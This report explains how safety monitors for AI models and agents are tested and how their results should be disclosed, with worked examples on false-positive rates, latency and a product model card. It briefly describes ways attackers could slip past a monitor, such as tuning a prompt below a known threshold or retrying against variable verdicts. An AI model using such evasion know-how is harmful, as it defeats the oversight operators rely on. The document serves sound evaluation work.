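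Pooling all items from several datasets gives the largest dataset the most influence on the combined figure, while averaging the datasets' rates gives a set of 14 items as much influence as one of 2,000. Pooling is appropriate if the mixture of items matches real use. Otherwise, the separate rates are more informative than either average.

Median latency can leave out the slower stage of a two-stage monitor. Suppose a fast first stage decides 95% of items in 0.4 milliseconds, and the other 5% also go through a guard model and take 25 milliseconds in total. The median is 0.4 milliseconds, the mean is about 1.6 and the 99th percentile is 25. The median is correct for a typical item, but it would be the same if the guard model took ten seconds. The delay for items that reach the second stage therefore needs its own figure, particularly since suspicious items are the most likely to reach it.

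### Baselines and matched false-alarm rates

Whether a monitor is "faster" or "better" depends on what it is compared with. Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard is 424 times faster than SafePred, which uses a language model to predict the consequences of each action, but only 3.3 times faster than TRACES, a more efficient competitor. Both figures are correct, but only the second is relevant to an operator who is already considering efficient monitors. Similarly, Anthropic's claim of 40 times less compute is a comparison with the most expensive system in the study.

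Developers sometimes have to rebuild a competitor's monitor because the original is not public. Ant Group rebuilt Anthropic's probe and another company's, giving them the same architecture and training data as SingProbe. This is a good way to compare training methods, since nothing else differs, but it gives little information about the systems the other companies run, which have their own data and designs.

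Comparing monitors by detection rate alone can be misleading when their false-alarm rates differ. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard detected the largest share of unsafe runs, 76.9%, but wrongly interrupted 29.4% of safe ones. Another monitor, AgentDoG-1.5, detected 76.6% of unsafe runs and wrongly interrupted 19.6% of safe ones. Most operators would prefer AgentDoG-1.5 on these results.

A matched comparison avoids this by setting both systems to the same false positive rate. Mishra and colleagues used one to test whether monitors that read activations catch more than the monitored model already refuses. The median refusal rate across the 15 models was 4.5% for harmless reworded prompts and 32% for harmful ones. For each model, the researchers set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused.

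Latent Guard normally reads the activations at the end of the user's request. There it caught 23% of the harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. When the researchers moved it to the last position before the answer begins, it caught 44%. That is 12 percentage points more than the refusals caught, but the median gain for an individual model was only 7.4 points.

The difference between the median rates can differ from the median gain because the medians can come from different models. Suppose three models refuse 20%, 32% and 60% of harmful prompts, and their monitors catch 27%, 44% and 62%. The medians are 32% and 44%, a difference of 12 points. The individual gains are 7, 12 and 2 points, so the median gain is 7 points. An operator who wants to know what the monitor would add to one model needs the median gain and the range of gains.

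Part of the gain also comes from how the researchers counted refusals. They searched each reply for stock phrases, so a refusal worded differently counted as an answer. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts that were counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. The 32% therefore understates how often the models withheld harmful help. Further tests indicated that Latent Guard, when applied just before the answer, mostly detects the model's decision about whether to refuse. It can still catch some requests that the model answers, but it tends to share the model's mistakes, so it is a poor independent check.

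Even a matched comparison depends on the harmless prompts that set the threshold. A linear probe trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, reading the end of the request, had these median gains over the model's refusals:

| Harmless prompts used for matching | Gain in harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| All 536 | −2 points |
| 300 requests in jailbreak-style wording | −8 points |
| 236 requests with alarming words | +47 points |

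The probe had learned not to react to alarming words, so matching on those prompts allowed a very low threshold. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak-style wording, while the model refused 4% of them. A developer could have published the 47-point gain as a matched comparison, but it would have been useless for a service that receives both kinds of prompt. The result for all 536 prompts is fairer but not very precise, because each model's threshold depends on only about 24 flagged prompts.

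### A product's headline figures

The Mastyf AI Research Team's 2026 model card, *Mastyf Guard 1.5B (AI Agent Perimeter Defense)*, advertises a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls. Its headline results are an AUC of 0.994, a recall of 99.22% and a median delay of 0.36 milliseconds. According to the card, the 10,000 test cases, 6,823 of them attacks, came from three public collections and synthetic business workflows. The card also reports that the checks ran on an ordinary processor, with a p95 delay of 1.83 milliseconds and a p99 of 4.75 milliseconds. However, it gives neither precision nor the FPR needed to calculate it.

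Because attacks make up 68% of the cases, precision would look good at almost any FPR. Even a monitor that flagged everything would have a precision of 68%. At an FPR of 10%, the 3,177 harmless cases would produce about 318 false alarms, compared with 6,770 true ones, so precision would be 95.5%. In the service with 100 harmful exchanges in a million, the same monitor would raise about 99 true alarms and 100,000 false ones a day, so precision would be 0.1%. At an FPR of 1%, precision would be 99.5% on the test cases and about 1% in the service.

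The AUC narrows down the missing FPR only slightly. An AUC of 0.994 means that if every attack is paired with every harmless case, the monitor scores the harmless case higher in 0.6% of pairs. The monitor missed 53 attacks, or 0.78%, and each must score below every harmless case it wrongly flagged. The share of pairs ranked wrongly in this way is therefore at least 0.78% times the FPR. If the AUC and the recall refer to the same scores, the FPR can't exceed about 77% (0.6 / 0.78), but it may be far lower. It would be about 0.4% if the developers had calculated the AUC from yes-or-no verdicts. A buyer can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

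The 0.36 milliseconds is for what the card calls the "fast-path", and the card gives a delay of less than 25 milliseconds for the full language model. It doesn't state how many of the 10,000 cases reached the language model, but the average check on one public collection, InjecAgent, took 0.03 milliseconds. That is far too fast for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an ordinary processor, so simpler rules must have decided nearly all of those cases. The product also blocks any tool that is not on a list of permitted tools, which may explain both the speed and the recall. This can be a good defence, but if it does explain the results, they give little evidence about the language model the product is named after.

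The comparison with competitors also uses the fast path's time, which makes Meta's Llama Guard 3, at 185 milliseconds, appear about 500 times slower. Compared with the full language model's 25 milliseconds, it would be about seven times slower. The card also gives no false positive rate for any competitor, so their lower recall may reflect stricter thresholds.

The card reports separate recall figures for four public collections:

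| Collection | Attacks | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 2,108 | 2,100 | 99.62% |
| BIPIA | 50 | 42 | 84.00% |
| Garak | 14 | 10 | 71.43% |
| AgentDefenseBench | 955 | 932 | 97.61% |
| Published combined result | 2,172 | 2,152 | 99.08% |

The combined result leaves out AgentDefenseBench without explanation, and 97% of the attacks it includes come from InjecAgent. Including all four collections would lower the combined result only to 98.6%, but the unweighted average of the four rates is 88%. The two lowest rates are very uncertain because they are based on only 14 and 50 attacks. They still suggest that an operator who expects attacks unlike those in InjecAgent should not plan for a recall of 99%.

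## What a report must disclose for outsiders to judge it

Buyers, regulators and other researchers usually can't rerun a developer's test, so they have to rely on the published results. They often apply those results to a service with different traffic and a different share of harmful requests. An adequate report lets them estimate how many alarms the monitor would raise in that service, how much harm it would catch and how long users would wait, with a margin of error for each.

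### Four counts and what follows from them

Most of these estimates start from four counts: harmful items flagged, harmful items missed, harmless items flagged and harmless items passed. These counts give the true positive rate and false positive rate, which readers can combine with their own base rate to calculate precision.

A report should also state how many items the developer tested, because the margins of error on the two rates depend on it. Suppose the monitor in the invented service with a million exchanges a day has a measured FPR of 1%. If the developer tested 100 harmless items, the plausible range is about 2,000 to 54,000 false alarms a day. With 20,000 items, it narrows to about 8,700 to 11,500.

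Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It gives the example of two language models that score 83 and 87 on 100 questions. The interval for the lower score runs from 74% to 89%, so the difference may be due to chance.

When two monitors score the same items, readers can compare them more precisely if the report gives the results for each item. Suppose the monitors catch 166 and 174 of 200 harmful prompts, so their confidence intervals overlap widely. If the better one caught everything the other did plus eight more, a difference that one-sided would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If it caught 28 prompts that the other missed, and missed 20 that the other caught, chance could easily explain the difference. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers need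 the item-level results to tell them apart.

Readers also need the TPR for each kind of harm, because the mix in their own service may differ from the mix in the test:

expected TPR = sum over all kinds of harm of (share of harmful traffic × TPR for that kind).

### The items a report should contain

Each item in the table lets a reader detect a particular error, most of which the earlier examples have shown in practice.

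| Item | What the report should give | Error a reader can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and dates of the data | Who wrote or recorded the items, when, and how the developer selected them | A result on prepared text presented as performance in live use |
| Independence | Number of separate templates or scenarios, and how the developer split them between training and testing | Near-copies of training items in the test, or a margin of error that is too narrow |
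| Labels | Who labelled the items, by what rules, how often labellers agreed, and what happened to disputed items | False alarms that were really correct, or a test without difficult cases |
| Counts and unit | Harmful and harmless items, how many of each the monitor flagged, and whether an item is a prompt, a step or a whole run | High precision that comes from a test full of attacks, or a low rate per step that disturbs many tasks |
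| Threshold | Target FPR, calibration data, and whether the developer fixed the threshold before the test | A threshold tuned on the test items |
| TPR and FPR | Rates for each category, with intervals | An average that hides a kind of harm the monitor nearly always misses |
| Selection | How many versions and random seeds the developer tried, and which data decided between them | The lucky best of many attempts |
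| Hardware and load | Processor, number of requests per second, and number of timed checks | A speed that users would see only on an idle machine |
| Clock | Where timing starts and stops, with the median and high percentiles | A component's time presented as the whole delay |
| Exclusions | Items the developer removed, inputs over the length limit, timeouts, and what the service does with each | Failures that never entered the rates |
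| Versions | Monitor, monitored model and surrounding software, with dates | An old result applied to a changed system |
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid for it, and their ties to the developer | An interest in a good result |

Labelling errors matter most when the FPR is very low. If 1% of the items labelled harmless are actually harmful and the monitor flags exactly those, its measured FPR is 1% even though all of those flags are correct. When software assigns the labels, the report should also state how often people agreed with it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends checking automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

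A report must say when the tests were run, because operators change their safeguards without announcing it. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests which biology questions AI models refuse to answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that companies are modifying their safeguards. A result labelled with only a model's name and a year may therefore describe a system that no longer exists.

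Monitors built on language models may also give different verdicts on the same item. A TPR of 70% can mean that the monitor always catches the same 70% of harmful prompts, or that it catches each harmful prompt 70% of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this distinction for AI agents and recommends publishing how much the results for each task vary between runs. For a monitor, the variation matters because an attacker can send the same prompt again. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 66% (1 − 0.7³) if verdicts vary at random, compared with 30% if they are fixed.

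### A rewritten claim

The advertisement for the hypothetical monitor read "AUC 0.95, 0.4 ms per check". An adequate version, with all figures invented, could be:

> Monitor 2.3 blocks an exchange (a prompt with its answer) if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Before scoring any test items, the developer set the threshold for an FPR of 1% on 20,000 harmless exchanges from March 2026. The harmless test items are a random sample of exchanges from one chat service in April 2026. The monitor flagged 230 of 20,000, an FPR of 1.15% (95% interval 1.0% to 1.3%). Two reviewers read all 230 and judged them harmless. The sample contained another 600 exchanges of more than 8,000 tokens, which the service refuses without checking. Outside experts wrote the 600 harmful test items in April 2026, each from a separate scenario. The monitor caught 300, a TPR of 50% (46% to 54%). It caught 130 of 200 on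 cyberattacks (58% to 71%), 118 of 200 on fraud (52% to 66%) and 52 of 200 on weapons (20% to 32%). The AUC was 0.95. Computing a score takes 0.4 ms on average on one processor core, with the data in memory. Over 500,000 checks in the running service, at 40 checks a second, the median time from sending an exchange to receiving the verdict was 3.1 ms and the 99th percentile was 48 ms. In 0.3% of cases no verdict arrived within 100 ms, and the service let the exchange through. The results apply to the chat model's version of 1 April 2026. The developer trained one version of the monitor and ran all the tests itself.

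A reader can now calculate what the monitor would do in a service with a million exchanges a day. If the share of long exchanges is the same as in the sample, the service would refuse about 40,000 harmless exchanges a day, 11,000 because of false alarms and 29,000 because they exceed the length limit. The FPR of 1.15% doesn't include those 29,000. About 3,000 exchanges a day would pass without a verdict.

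The expected TPR depends on the mix of harmful exchanges the service receives. If 80% concern cyberattacks and 10% each concern fraud and weapons, the expected TPR is about 61%. If 80% concern weapons and 10% each concern the other two, it is about 33%. The original advertisement fits both services equally well, so a buyer cannot tell from it which rate to expect.

The full statement is too long for an advertisement, but a single line can give one operating point and a realistic delay: "Catches 50% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1.15% of harmless ones; 99% of verdicts arrive within 48 ms at 40 checks a second." The details can go in a linked report. This line sounds much less impressive than an AUC of 0.95, which may be one reason developers prefer the AUC.

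### Standards for reporting AI tests

Developers of AI models usually publish their test results in a model card or system card, a document that accompanies a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) traces the format to a 2019 proposal and describes it as the most widely adopted way to report a model's performance and risks. It also finds that these documents often omit basic details of how the developer ran a test.

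STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Much of it would also suit a monitor, including the number of test items, the quality control for grading, the exact model version, the margin of error and the number of runs. It also covers which results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered those conditions before the test. But because the checklist concerns the model's abilities, a developer could satisfy every point without publishing a monitor's false positive rate, alarm threshold or delay.

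STREAM addresses monitors only in a question about which safety measures were active during the test. The answer can change what a result means. If a model answers few questions about dangerous viruses, it may lack the knowledge, or a monitor may have blocked its answers. In the second case, someone who gets around the monitor may obtain the information.

STREAM also covers only the quality of the report, so a developer could satisfy the checklist by fully describing a poor test. That description would still be useful, because readers could see that the test was poor. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three model reports that AI companies had published before the checklist existed, to find where more detail would have helped readers most.

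The US standards institute NIST has drafted broader voluntary guidance, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. According to the Princeton comment, the draft covers statistical uncertainty, results for individual items, the release of transcripts and the careful wording of claims. It focuses on what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. The international network's guidance of July 2026 builds on the draft but leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, which a reader of a monitor's results would need most.

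The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, sets out five steps in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then explains why the evidence is sufficient. The evidence may come from red-teaming, existing datasets or automatic attacks. The steps can therefore be adapted to many systems, but two developers could follow them and publish results that no one can compare.

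GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared tests, results for each category of biological risk, and false-positive rates on harmless prompts. It also recommends that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. For a monitor, this would mean one set of rates for a public chat service and another for businesses that connect through their own software, if the thresholds or the traffic differ. GovAI adds that current evaluations largely focus on model-level safeguards and don't cover monitoring after release.

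The closest match for the disclosure table is STARD, a medical checklist for reporting how accurately a test separates sick from healthy people. It requires researchers to report how they selected participants, which cut-off they used and whether they chose it beforehand. They must also provide a table of test results against true conditions, with margins of error, and account for missing or unclear results. Developers could apply these points to a monitor almost unchanged, but they would have to add server load, timeouts and model updates, which play no part in most medical tests.

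### Laws and company reports

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more general than any of these checklists. According to the international network, an appendix to its safety chapter requires model tests to show internal validity, external validity (the results also hold under real conditions) and reproducibility. A developer applying this standard to a monitor would have to compare its false positive rate on test data with its alarms on real traffic. But requiring valid tests doesn't by itself make the four counts public.

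Other laws rely on what companies have already promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the frameworks in which twelve AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, and notes that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into reporting requirements. Under such a law, whether a company must report monitor performance depends on what its framework says. A company that has promised to keep the false positive rate below a stated limit could be held to that limit, while one that has promised only to "monitor for misuse" could comply without publishing any rate.

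Regulators have gone further with medical devices. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU law requires manufacturers to keep collecting evidence about a device after it goes on sale, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has final guidance on planning changes to devices that use AI. Similar rules for monitors would require developers to repeat their measurements after each model update. Such rules would still have little research to draw on. Of the 262 papers on testing AI agents that Mirto and colleagues classified, only 14 dealt mainly with whether results remain valid over time.

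There is also no settled method for a law to refer to. NIST (2026), a report based on three workshops and a literature review, records repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. In July 2026, NIST also published draft templates for public documents about AI systems. Such templates would be a natural place to include a monitor's operating point.

Without common rules, each company decides how much to disclose. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 blog post, compared what four companies had published about their protections against biological misuse. All four said that their most powerful models might have dangerous abilities and that they had responded with safeguards. The post found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their classifiers and decent evidence that these were fairly robust. Google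 DeepMind also used classifiers, but its report included almost no information about them.

Research papers may contain far more detail than model reports. The Google DeepMind study of Gemini monitors gives separate error rates for nine datasets, though these monitors look for cyberattacks, not biological misuse. To apply such figures to a product, a reader needs to know whether the product runs the same monitor at the same threshold. A model report could give this information in one sentence with a version number.

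### Reasons for withholding details

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. An attacker who has a copy of the monitor and knows its threshold can rewrite a harmful prompt until it scores below that threshold, without sending any requests to the service. Test prompts may contain dangerous information or working jailbreaks, and real traffic contains private conversations. Competitors could also learn from a detailed description of how a monitor works.

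These reasons for withholding information apply to only a small part of the disclosure table, because counts, error rates and delays reveal almost nothing about a monitor's design. The AI Security Institute accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and that a developer need not share all of them with everyone involved. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada separates the public from trusted bodies such as governments, and from the developer of the tested system, who may need to know exactly how an attack worked.

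Companies have also misused secrecy. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Nothing suggests that AI companies have done anything similar with their monitors. But the same people often build a monitor, choose its test and write the report, so outsiders have reason to want more than the developer's word.

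A developer can publish the rates at a threshold without publishing the threshold. Readers lose little, since a score of 0.83 has no meaning outside the monitor that produced it. But they can't verify whether the developer fixed the threshold before the test or uses the same one in the live service. A published flag rate offers a partial check, because it can't be noticeably lower than the false positive rate on the same traffic. If a report gives a false positive rate of 1.15% and the service flags only 0.05% of exchanges, either the threshold is different or the live traffic is much easier than the test data.

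Rates by category are harder to publish safely. Attackers could learn from the invented statement above that the monitor misses about three quarters of weapons requests. A developer might publish only the overall TPR of 50% and give the separate rates to an outside evaluator. Ordinary readers then can't adjust the figure to their own traffic, and they have to rely on the evaluator to object if the monitor performs very badly in one category.

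For private traffic, totals are often enough for outsiders to judge a monitor. Suppose an operator reports that its service handled 30 million exchanges in a month, that the monitor flagged 345,000, and that reviewers read a random 2,000 of these and found nine harmful ones. Without seeing any conversations, a reader can calculate a flag rate of 1.15% and a precision of about 0.45%, with a plausible range of 0.24% to 0.85%, so the month's flags contained roughly 800 to 2,900 harmful exchanges. Outsiders still can't check that the sample was random or that the reviewers judged it correctly, and the totals don't show how much harm the monitor missed.

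An independent evaluator with confidential access can check much of this. For details that are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The statement is more useful if it specifies what the evaluator did. An evaluator who rescores the developer's own test items can confirm the arithmetic and the version of the monitor, but has to draw a new sample from the logs and have it labelled independently to find out whether the developer left out difficult items.

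*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that auditors who can examine logs and monitoring systems give better assurance, but that their access makes leaks more likely. Auditors inside the company reduce this risk but may be less independent than outside ones. According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, the UK institute planned to keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and to publish only selected results. Readers of those results have to trust the institute because they can't check its methods or the developer's.

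Developers can't tune a monitor to a sealed test set, because they don't see it in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests AI models on such data, starting with models that process images and text. For language models, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada suggests publishing part of a test set and holding back the rest, so that evaluators can compare the results on the two parts.

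The sealed part has to be large enough for this comparison. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of 400 public harmful prompts and 78% of 400 sealed ones of the same kind. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five, so the developer has probably fitted the monitor to the public prompts. With only 50 sealed prompts, the margin would be about 12 points, and chance could explain nearly all of the difference.

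Sealed prompts can also lose their secrecy after one test, because a developer who runs the monitor on its own servers can record the prompts and train on them before the next test. An evaluator can prevent this by running the monitor on their own machines, but then the developer must hand over the software. The evaluator can instead write new prompts for each test, but this makes results from different years harder to compare. A secret set of harmful prompts measures only the TPR. To verify the FPR, the evaluator also needs a sample of the service's ordinary traffic, which only the operator can provide.
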